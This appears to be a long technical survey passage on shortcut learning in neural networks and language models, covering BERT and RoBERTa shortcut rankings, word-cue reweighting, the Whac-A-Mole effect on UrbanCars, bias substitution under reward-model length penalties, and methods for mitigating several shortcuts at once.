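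| Dataset | Working shortcut | BERT (kilobits) | RoBERTa (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | Position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| NaturalQuestions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Correlated word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
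| ReClor | Correlated word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The preferred shortcut has the shortest description in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD. Totals are comparable only within a dataset, because the training sets differed in size. The RACE sets had 3,000 questions with four options each, so a model that learned nothing would need two bits per question, or 6 kilobits in total, to describe the answers. BERT needed 0.17 bits per question when the correlated word predicted the answer and 1.39 when overlap did. In ReClor, with 300 questions, overlap lowered the total only from 0.60 to 0.55 kilobits, so BERT learned almost nothing from it.

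Shinoda and colleagues also found that the loss was lower and changed less around models that used the preferred shortcuts, roughly as Scimeca and colleagues had found for networks that used colour.

Finally, they varied the share of exceptions in BERT's training data from 0 to 100%, one shortcut at a time. BERT did equally well on exceptions and ordinary examples when exceptions made up 70% of the data for position, 80% for the correlated word and 90% for overlap. For word matching and type matching, it did better on ordinary examples at almost every share. The researchers conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer exceptions, and that changing the share of exceptions is not enough to remove those that are harder to learn.

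That conclusion is less secure than the ranking, because equal accuracy shows that a model has stopped using a shortcut only if the two kinds of question are otherwise equally difficult. A question whose answer is in a sentence with quite different wording may be harder anyway, in which case the gap for word matching would remain even in a model that ignored the shortcut. Shinoda and colleagues also cite Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that models learning simple grammatical tasks needed more exceptions to a cue when it was easier to extract. However, Lovering and colleagues looked for low error on the exceptions, not equal performance.

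### Reweighting thousands of word cues

A researcher can list the few rules based on position and word matching, but word cues number in the thousands, and a single sentence contains many that point to different labels. Deleting the examples that support a cue can also create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word evidence against contradiction. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) reports a test in which researchers removed entailments with high overlap and contradictions with negated hypotheses from MNLI. A model trained on the remaining data by empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored only 58.9% on MNLI and 54.3% on HANS.

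Serrano and colleagues kept the examples and changed their weights. They looked for a weight $q_i$ for each training example such that every word $j$ and every label $y$ satisfied

$$\frac{\sum_i q_i \,\mathbf{1}\{\text{example } i \text{ contains } j \text{ and has label } y\}}{\sum_i q_i \,\mathbf{1}\{\text{example } i \text{ contains } j\}} = \frac{1}{\text{number of labels}}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. If the weights satisfied the equation exactly, no word on its own would predict a label. With thousands of words, an exact solution may not exist, so the researchers minimised the squared deviations.

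The researchers applied the method to SNLI, MNLI, QQP (Quora question pairs) and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives the average distance from a balanced label distribution for single words, and from the overall label distribution for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words. The researchers did not report word pairs for MNLI.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before and after | Word pairs, before and after |
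|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | – |

Balancing the single words made word pairs more predictive in three of the datasets. In the fourth, MNLI, balancing failed even for single words, which had been close to balanced from the start. MNLI's word cues were therefore the weakest of the four on average. Models trained on MNLI still fail on HANS, so balanced words do not rule out shortcuts based on the relation between two sentences.

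The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa on the three successfully reweighted datasets. They tested whether it was more accurate when a strongly correlated word appeared with its usual label than when it appeared with an unusual one. For SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias weakened but remained strong, with p-values of at most 0.000012. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if errors were equally likely in both groups.) For QNLI, the fine-tuned models no longer showed clear bias. Smaller networks trained from scratch were biased on all three datasets, so pretraining cannot be the only source of the bias.

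One possible explanation is that models learn the word cues indirectly through word pairs. Another is that reweighting gives unusual examples more weight without making them more varied. A third, from the max-margin analysis, is that reweighting does not change the final solution once a model can fit every training example. Serrano and colleagues' test does not distinguish between these explanations. It also measures only whether a bias is detectable, not its size. They suspect that the unusual examples are sometimes of lower quality, which may account for some of the difference.

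### Shortcuts in prompted language models

Large language models can do these tasks without fine-tuning, from an instruction alone or with a few solved examples in the prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes preferences a model already has, such as favouring the option listed first, from shortcuts it acquires from the examples. If the example sentences that mention cities are all negative, a model may label the next sentence about a city as negative too. The model's parameters do not change, so explanations based on gradient descent do not directly apply to shortcuts acquired this way.

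In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on six shortcuts. They took the test sets for the three kinds of overlap from HANS and made the others by altering MNLI pairs. In the negation test, for example, they appended a harmless true statement such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The table shows part of the results for GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 model. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

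| Model and prompt | Unaltered MNLI | Constituent, entailment | Constituent, non-entailment | Negation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, instruction only | 85.6% | 96.7% | 80.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 83.9% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 57.7% | 77.8% | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 57.8% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 45.2% |
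| Llama 2 70B, step by step | 60.3% | 72.0% | 25.3% | 56.6% |

When GPT-4 was given only an instruction, the added negation lowered its accuracy by 31 points and its answers shifted towards contradiction, as expected if it relied on the shortcut. But some of the loss evidently comes from the odd padding rather than the negation. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when phrases with no negative word, such as "and red is red", were repeated five times at various places in the text.

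Three randomly chosen MNLI examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on constituent non-entailments by 12 points but made Llama 2 answer "entailment" almost every time. Reasoning step by step helped in many tests, but it lowered GPT-4's accuracy on subsequence non-entailments from 73.5% to 61.3%.

Both Yuan and colleagues and Song and colleagues report that larger models are often more prone to shortcuts. In the HANS tests, the Llama 2 results support this mainly when the prompt contains examples. The smallest, middle and largest models then scored 75.3%, 48.5% and 3.6% on lexical overlap non-entailments, but with only an instruction they scored 40.0%, 42.2% and 40.7%. Song and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models are better at learning new rules from examples, including wrong ones. In Tu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, however, larger models relied on overlap less. The effect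 of size therefore seems to depend on whether a model learns from three examples or from hundreds of thousands.

Yuan and colleagues tested the shortcuts separately, so their results do not show whether two misleading cues cause the kind of joint failure seen in UrbanCars, and the models they tested are old. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested eight large language models by removing whole classes of words, such as nouns or verbs, or changing the word order. Earlier models fine-tuned on MNLI had kept most of their accuracy on such sentences, even when people could hardly label them. Large language models might do the same because they had memorised the benchmark, so the researchers also wrote new items. All eight models showed the same shortcut pattern on the new items, so memorisation cannot explain it.

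Fine-tuning can still introduce shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) found that text length served as a shortcut for detecting fake news and sarcasm in three languages. As with image shortcuts, the usual random train-test split cannot reveal the reliance on length. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examines the problem in agents that learn when to use a tool through reinforcement learning. Its training questions contain irrelevant cues that an agent could mistake for a reason to search, such as a fake web-index tag before questions from a search dataset.

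### Answering without the question or the image

A benchmark may permit a shortcut that a model does not use when it sees the full input. Researchers often look for shortcuts by hiding part of the input, as Gururangan and colleagues did with the premise. Models can score highly on many multiple-choice benchmarks from the answer options alone, but Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that this measure exaggerates the problem.

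Suppose a model must choose between a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine without seeing the question. It could use a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. To separate these cases, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. They counted a shortcut only if the models found the right answer but guessed a different question.

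On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of items with apparent shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The remaining share was 12% for MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and 31% for the common-sense benchmark HellaSwag. The lower figures may leave out some cases, because a model may sometimes guess the question by remembering it. The researchers found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

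The shortcuts had little effect on full tests. Ten models averaged 73% on the items with shortcuts and 77% on the others, and removing those with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, they would probably have scored higher on the items that contained them, unless those items were harder in other ways.

Visual benchmarks raise the same issue when a model can answer without the image. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish what a model already knows from what it could learn from patterns in the test. They divided each benchmark into five parts, trained a text-only model (Qwen2-7B) on the questions and answers in four of them, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. The table compares the model's scores before and after this training.

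| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench (basic visual tasks) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMMU (university-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which leave patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Books appear in 64 of CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, and they are the right answer in 60. MMMU has few such patterns, yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

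Fine-tuning can teach a model the answer patterns in a benchmark. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions about other scenes, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement did not require the video. They then removed 54% of the test questions, mostly those that were easy to guess from the answer patterns. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The smaller drop with the video suggests that the model also used the video. Measuring how often it follows the patterns when the video contradicts them would require a different test, such as counting questions about rooms with five chairs.

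## Why removing one shortcut can worsen errors tied to another

A researcher who knows of only one shortcut in a dataset can train a network to rely on it less, but the network may then make more mistakes when a different shortcut is misleading. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which another mole pops up as soon as the player hits one. Their clearest evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and an object beside the car each match the car's category in 95% of the training images.

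### Correcting one cue in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues trained networks with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which divides the training data into labelled groups and concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. When only the backgrounds are labelled, the groups are the four combinations of car category and background, and the method has no information about the object. The table shows how many points accuracy fell below its in-distribution level when one or both cues were misleading.

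| Shortcut labels | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | ERM | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object | ERM | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Both | ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

(ERM does not train on the shortcut labels. Its results vary slightly because the researchers used the labels to decide when to stop training.)

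With background labels, group DRO reduced the background gap by 10 points but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels, it nearly eliminated the object gap but doubled the background gap. The joint gap shrank in both cases. Three other methods that use shortcut labels also widened the gap for the unlabelled cue, by 2 to 45 points.

Group DRO removed less of the background's influence than the small background gap suggests. When the object was misleading, the network trained with background labels still scored about 30 points higher if the background was right (69.1%) than if it was wrong (39.5%).

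The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on pictures with altered textures, which made the network less sensitive to texture. But adding a watermark to carton pictures then raised its accuracy on them by 36 points, compared with 30 before the retraining. They suggest that altering the textures leaves the watermark visible or even makes it stand out more. However, the validation set has only 50 carton pictures, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

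### Guessing the shortcut from early mistakes

Some methods try to infer the missing labels from a partly trained network. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses its first network to divide the data into groups. Both methods correct whichever shortcut the first network learned.

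In UrbanCars, networks learn the background before the object, so after one epoch a network tends to misclassify images whose background doesn't match the label. Giving those images more weight when training a second network makes the background less useful for predicting the label. But the object matches the label in about 95% of images with a mismatched background, so the second network can still use it to reduce its loss.

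| Method | First network's training | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| JTT | 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT | 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL | 1 epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL | 2 epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

Training the first network for one more epoch reversed the pattern. Li and colleagues explain that the network had by then also learned the object, so the methods could infer the object labels better. This accounts for the smaller object gap but does not fully explain why the background gap became larger than under ERM, because after two epochs the first network's answers agreed with the background and the object about equally often.

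When Alavi repeated the one-epoch JTT experiment, the background gap shrank from 8.3 to 1.2 points, but the object gap grew from 10.1 to 16.4. The object gap had a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### How a correction removes accidental support

Alavi explains the effect with the additive rule, in which each cue adds its salience to the margin when it is right and subtracts it when it misleads. A shortcut is covered when training makes it uninformative, for instance by giving every bird a random background. If researchers edit every training image this way, the covered shortcut's salience falls to zero, so it no longer affects the margin $M(F)$ on images where the shortcuts in $F$ mislead.

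In the earlier example, the bird predicts the label correctly 92% of the time, the background 95% and the watermark 90%. Their saliences are 2.44, 2.94 and 2.20. The table gives the margin for each flip group, and a negative margin means an error.

| Misleading shortcuts | Nothing covered | Watermark covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 5.39 | 4.64 | 2.44 |
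| Background | 1.70 | −0.50 | 4.64 | 2.44 |
| Watermark | 3.19 | 5.39 | 0.25 | 2.44 |
| Both | −2.70 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 2.44 |

Before any correction, the model correctly classifies a waterbird on land if the image has a waterbird watermark, because the bird and the watermark together outweigh the background. Covering the watermark reduces the margin in favor of "waterbird" by 2.20, and the model starts to make errors on these images. If the background is covered instead, the model still classifies every group correctly.

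In general, covering shortcut $j$ lowers the margin by $s_j$ in every group where $j$ was right. A group goes from correct to incorrect exactly when its margin before the correction satisfies

$$0 < M(F) \le s_j$$

The images with a misleading background meet this condition when the watermark is covered, because 1.70 is below 2.20. The images with a misleading watermark narrowly fail to meet it when the background is covered, because 3.19 is above 2.94.

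The small average margin matters because real images vary in how clearly they show the bird. If margins within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, covering the background lowers accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 98% to 57%. The average margin in that group would still favor the correct class, but a researcher would observe a severe Whac-A-Mole effect.

Covering the strongest shortcut can cause errors even without such variation. Alavi gives an example with a core feature that is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts that are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. When only the 88% shortcut misleads, the margin is 2.74. Covering the 95% shortcut lowers the margin by 2.94, to −0.20, which causes an error. If the 88% shortcut is covered as well, the model classifies every group correctly.

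### Why the worst group does not get worse

The smallest margin always belongs to the images on which every uncovered shortcut misleads. None of those shortcuts supports the right answer there, so covering one can only remove opposition. The smallest margin is

$$s_c - \sum_{j \in U} s_j$$

where $s_c$ is the core's salience and $U$ is the set of uncovered shortcuts. Covering shortcut $j$ raises this margin by $s_j$. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls in this model, even while accuracy on other groups does. This is also true if the core feature is sometimes wrong in the test data, provided it is wrong equally often in every group.

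The model classifies every group correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the shortcuts that haven't been corrected for. This takes the fewest corrections when the most salient shortcuts are corrected first. In the bird example, correcting for the background is enough, because the bird's salience of 2.44 exceeds the watermark's 2.20.

A researcher who chose between the two corrections by in-distribution accuracy would pick the model that fails whenever the background is misleading. With the watermark covered, the model follows the background whenever the background and the bird conflict, so it is right on 95% of in-distribution images. With the background covered, the model follows the bird and is right on only 92%.

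### Lost support or greater reliance?

According to Li and colleagues, correcting one shortcut amplifies reliance on another. In Alavi's model with noisy cues, however, each cue that the correction doesn't cover keeps exactly the same weight. A wider gap can therefore result entirely from losing the help that the corrected shortcut accidentally provided.

Whether this counts as greater reliance depends on what researchers measure. In the bird example with nothing covered, changing the background of an in-distribution image changes the answer only if the bird and the watermark disagree, which happens in 16.4% of images. With the watermark covered, changing the background changes every answer. Reliance on the background therefore rises sharply when measured by changed answers, but it stays the same when measured by the change in score, which is 5.89 in both cases.

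When no cue is ever wrong in training, covering one shortcut can make the other weights appear to grow, because the max-margin solution has a fixed total length. In one of Alavi's simulations, the normalised weight on a shortcut that was not covered rose from 0.467 to 0.548. The core's weight grew by the same factor, so the balance between the two did not change.

Accuracy on the group in which both shortcuts mislead can help distinguish between the two explanations. If a correction only removes one shortcut's contribution, this accuracy should not fall. It rose in all eight of Li and colleagues' experiments with labels for a single shortcut.

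CutMix is a general-purpose augmentation method that pastes a patch of one training picture into another and mixes their labels. On UrbanCars, it reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but widened the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. Accuracy on images where both cues were misleading fell from 28.4% to 10.1%. The object gave no support on those images, so losing its support cannot explain the drop. The network must have given the background more weight or the car less.

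### How much of the damage lost support explains

The published accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how much damage lost support should cause. Let $A_1$ be a network's accuracy under ERM when one shortcut misleads, and $A_{12}$ its accuracy when a second shortcut misleads too. The second shortcut adds its salience to the margin in the first case and subtracts it in the second, so removing it should put the margin halfway between. If margins are normally distributed with the same spread, the expected accuracy is

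$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(A_1) + \Phi^{-1}(A_{12})}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts an average margin into an accuracy.

The table applies this to two of Li and colleagues' methods and to Alavi's bird images with watermarks. Domain-independent training (DI) uses a separate output layer for each value of the labelled shortcut, and SUBG discards images until all labelled groups are the same size. For the bird images, Alavi randomised one shortcut in every training image. (The table leaves out group DRO because it only partly removed the labelled shortcut.)

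| Experiment | Corrected cue | Misleading cue | Accuracy under ERM | Expected after correction | Measured after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, DI | Background | Object | 86.5% | 61% | 67.7% |
| UrbanCars, DI | Object | Background | 82.2% | 57% | 58.1% |
| UrbanCars, SUBG | Background | Object | 86.5% | 61% | 56.2% |
| UrbanCars, SUBG | Object | Background | 82.2% | 57% | 32.9% |
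| Birds, ResNet-50 | Background | Watermark | 97.3% | 88% | 93.5% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Watermark | Background | 91.9% | 82% | 86.2% |
| Birds, last layer of CLIP | Background | Watermark | 96.2% | 87% | 89.5% |
| Birds, last layer of CLIP | Watermark | Background | 94.5% | 85% | 84.2% |

Seven of the eight measured accuracies are above the estimate or within about 5 points of it, so lost support is enough to explain most of the drop in accuracy. The exception is SUBG with object labels. SUBG discards about 90% of the training images in this setting, which may have made the network worse at recognising the cars themselves.

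Alavi also measured how much each cue moved the score. For the CLIP model, in which only the last layer was trained on the bird images, covering the background lowered the watermark's effect from 5.6 to 4.9, but accuracy on images with a misleading watermark still fell from 96.2% to 89.5%. This is good evidence that the Whac-A-Mole effect can occur without the model giving more weight to the remaining shortcut.

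The results are less clear when training changes the whole network. Covering the background raised the watermark's effect from 2.6 to 3.3 in the ResNet-50 and from 2.6 to 4.0 in a fully fine-tuned CLIP model. The overall scale of the scores varies between networks, so these increases do not prove that the watermark gained influence relative to the bird. When Alavi covered the watermark in the ResNet-50, the background's effect rose from 4.4 to 5.0, but the bird's also rose, from 9.3 to 11.2.

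### Tests with four and eight shortcuts

Alavi ran a wider test on cat and dog images with four artificial marks. Alavi trained networks with every possible set of marks covered, then recorded how accuracy on each flip group changed when one more mark was covered. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction, up if the newly covered mark had been misleading and down if it had been right. When the newly covered mark had been right and a mark still uncovered was misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

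These signs support the explanation that the model lost a mark that had pointed to the right answer, but they cannot rule out that it also gave the remaining marks somewhat more weight. Either change would lower accuracy on images where the newly covered mark had pointed to the right answer and another mark pointed to a wrong one.

The simple theory predicts that once all the misleading marks are covered, covering another mark won't change accuracy, but accuracy fell by an average of 8.5 points in these cases. Most of the loss came from covering the last remaining mark. Some animals were hard to recognise, and the network had classified them correctly only because that mark was right. The theory's flip groups exclude such images because the theory assumes an intact core.

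Of the 32 ways to cover one more mark, only two significantly lowered worst-group accuracy, each by less than a point and when accuracy was already close to zero. All 32 increased the average margin in the worst group. However, worst-group accuracy mostly stayed near zero until all four marks were covered, because each mark was a stronger cue than the animal.

The effect was larger in the version with eight marks. Alavi covered four and tested the networks on the 15 combinations in which at least one of the other four was misleading. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. It fell significantly for 11 combinations and rose for none. The other four combinations had only one misleading mark, which the remaining three outweighed.

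A simple vote among the four uncovered marks reproduces the new average. Suppose the network ignores the animal and gives each of these marks equal weight. It is right in the four combinations with one misleading mark, right half the time in the six with two, and wrong in the five with three or four. Its average accuracy is 46.7%. Increasing all four weights by the same factor would not change any of these answers, so the drop in accuracy could occur even if the network gave the uncovered marks no more weight than before.

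Yet a network can start using a shortcut it previously ignored. In one training run with four marks, randomising a faint stripe pattern changed the score by an average of only 0.08. After Alavi covered the other three marks and retrained the network, randomising the stripes changed the score by an average of 2.97. This fits the theory of gradient starvation, in which cues learned early reduce the training signal for the rest. Lost support and greater weight on the remaining shortcuts can therefore both contribute to the Whac-A-Mole effect.

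The effect is weaker when only some training examples are edited. In simulations of the linear model, 98.4% of the predicted declines occurred when every example was edited, but only 34.6% did when half were edited, because the covered shortcut kept some of its weight and still provided support.

### Bias substitution in reward models

A correction can also have side effects when the training signal is a score instead of a label. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers, usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, so developers may add a penalty for length.

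Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using a reinforcement learning method called GRPO and the score

$$\tilde{R} = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They used penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares the results without a penalty and with the largest one.

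| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and neither did the model's tendency to change its answers to please the user. Without a penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty must have caused the changes.

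Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts training pressure onto another. They suggest that penalising length discourages models from hedging, and reward models tend to treat the lack of hedging as confidence.

This can happen even if the reward model's treatment of confidence stays the same. Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting model's answers, with covariance $\sigma$, and that the score rises by $g$ for each unit of length. Training maximises the score with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting model. In this simplified case, removing the reward for length changes average confidence by

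$$-\frac{g\sigma}{\beta}$$

If confident answers tend to be shorter, $\sigma$ is negative and average confidence rises. As with lost support in classifiers, this side effect can occur without an increase in the weight on the other feature.

The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 0.15. The length penalty may have reduced accuracy directly, for example by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering.

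Standard tests of reward models can miss such side effects because they use a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of each answer's quality, these test scores cannot always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof varies only the starting language model and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, so the test scores are identical. Yet compared with training on the uncorrected reward, training on the corrected reward improves the answers of some of these language models and worsens those of others.

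To detect substitution, researchers have to examine the language model's answers after training and measure biases other than the one they corrected. None of the 30 published works on mitigation that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence of this kind. Twelve showed that answers improved after training but did not report how a stated set of other biases changed.

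## Training methods for several shortcuts at once

Correcting one shortcut can increase the errors tied to another, so researchers have developed training methods that target several at once. They differ mainly in how much information about the shortcuts they need. Some require a label for every shortcut in every training image. Others use only the ordinary training set and rely on a general assumption about how shortcuts behave.

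### Why training data alone are not enough

An assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that fruit of variety A is usually round and red, fruit of variety B is usually long and green, and each cue is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. In later harvests, shape might always be right while colour becomes misleading, or the reverse. The training data are the same either way, but a round green fruit is an A if shape is the reliable cue and a B if colour is. A classifier has to give one answer, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

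Alavi found this same symmetry between a core feature and a shortcut, and more training data cannot remove it. Lin and colleagues (2022) showed more broadly in *ZIN* that, without side information, training data is not in general enough to identify which features will remain reliable.

If we assume that the core feature is never wrong and every shortcut sometimes is, enough data will show which feature is the core one. UrbanCars meets this condition, because the car's body type defines the label, while the background and the object beside the car are each wrong 5% of the time. A method can therefore succeed on UrbanCars without shortcut labels and still fail on data where the core feature is noisy. A validation set in which the shortcuts no longer predict the label also helps, even if nobody has labelled the shortcuts, because a network's mistakes on it show which cues have stopped working.

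### Labels for every shortcut

Li and colleagues used labels for both shortcuts to divide the UrbanCars training set into eight groups, one for each combination of car, background and object. They tested four methods: group DRO; domain-independent training (DI); SUBG, which discards images to make the groups equal in size; and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Gap when both cues mislead | Accuracy when both cues mislead |
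|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | 69.2 | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 16.4 | 75.2% |
| DI | 89.0% | −0.4 | 89.4% |
| SUBG | 71.1% | 6.3 | 64.8% |
| DFR | 89.7% | 45.2 | 44.5% |

All four methods reduced the gap for each shortcut, so none showed the Whac-A-Mole effect, but their in-distribution accuracy fell by between 6 and 26.5 points. Each gap is measured from the method's own in-distribution accuracy, so a method with a small gap can still be inaccurate. SUBG's joint gap is only 6.3 points, yet it misclassifies more than a third of the images on which both cues are misleading.

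The small size of the rarest groups probably explains SUBG's result. UrbanCars has 4,000 training images per car category, and both cues mislead in only 10 of them. SUBG cuts all eight groups to that size, which leaves 80 of the 8,000 training images. With a third, equally predictive shortcut, the rarest groups would average half an image each.

Results also depend on the details of training. When Alavi retrained the last layer on balanced validation images, DFR's joint gap on a rebuilt version of UrbanCars was only 3.6 points. Because the same method can look weak in one paper and strong in another, ranking methods across papers is unreliable.

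Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), which Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, proposed, avoids dividing the data into ever smaller groups. It trains a separate network, called an encoder, to predict each labelled shortcut. The main network describes an image by a list of numbers $h$, and the encoder for shortcut $j$ describes it by a list $b_j$. In the first stage, the classifier receives the combination

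$$h' = h + \sum_j \alpha_j b_j$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for encoders whose output resembles $h$. The encoders already supply the shortcuts, so the main network presumably gains less by learning them itself.

In the second stage, the classifier receives only $h$. The researchers fine-tune the main network with the loss

$$\ell + \lambda\sum_j\left(\nabla_h \ell \cdot r_j\right)^2$$

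where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $\nabla_h \ell$ is its gradient with respect to $h$, and $r_j$ is the part of $b_j$ perpendicular to $h$. The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.01$, discourages the loss from depending on the directions that encode shortcuts.

Dwivedi and colleagues tested GMBM on digits whose foreground and background colours both served as shortcuts. At a correlation strength of 0.90, accuracy on unbiased test data rose from 82.5% with standard training to 96.1% with GMBM. At 0.99, it rose from 25.5% to 74.6%. An earlier method, BAdd, achieved most of this improvement, reaching 95.6% and 69.5%. On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender and the shortcuts were lipstick and heavy makeup, accuracy on images that conflicted with the makeup cue rose from 84.7% to 92.0%.

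GMBM's main practical weakness is that someone has to label every shortcut in the training data. Its penalty also almost disappears on ordinary examples, even if a shortcut still has a large effect on the score, because the gradient of the loss is close to zero whenever the network is confidently right. The CelebA results cover conflicts with lipstick and with makeup separately, so they do not show how well GMBM prevents failures when both conflict at once.

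Removing every labelled shortcut may not be necessary. In *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal*, Zheng and Makar (2022) start from a large set of labelled attributes, only some of which are shortcuts, and look for a subset that is enough to remove. Under Alavi's additive rule, removing a subset is enough once the core feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts, so the method saves effort only if the labels include the strongest shortcuts.

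### Known types of shortcut, but no labels

Labelling the shortcuts in a million images is impractical, but a researcher may know that backgrounds and watermarks are likely shortcuts and be able to alter them automatically. Li and colleagues argue that the alterations can conflict when one network is trained on all the altered images. For example, new textures can make a watermark stand out more.

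Last Layer Ensemble gives each type of image alteration its own last layer on top of a shared network. One last layer trains only on images with new backgrounds, another only on images with watermarks, and another on unaltered images. A separate classifier learns to recognise which alteration an image has undergone, and its predictions for a new image determine how much weight each last layer's scores receive. The method blocks this classifier's training signal from reaching the shared network, which might otherwise learn to represent the shortcuts more clearly.

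On UrbanCars, the method had an in-distribution accuracy of 96.7%, less than a point below ERM. Its gaps were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, compared with 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 for ERM. The method's gap for both cues is still larger than the sum of the other two. One possible reason is that each last layer trains on images with only one type of alteration, never on images in which both cues have changed.

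On ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained only the last layers and compared the full method with two simpler versions. The first uses one last layer for all the altered images. The second keeps the separate last layers but averages their scores with equal weights. The table gives the results in percentage points, except for ordinary accuracy.

| Measure | ERM | One last layer | Equal averaging | Full method |
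|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 76.4% | 76.0% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy lost with a watermark | 25.4 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 6.2 |
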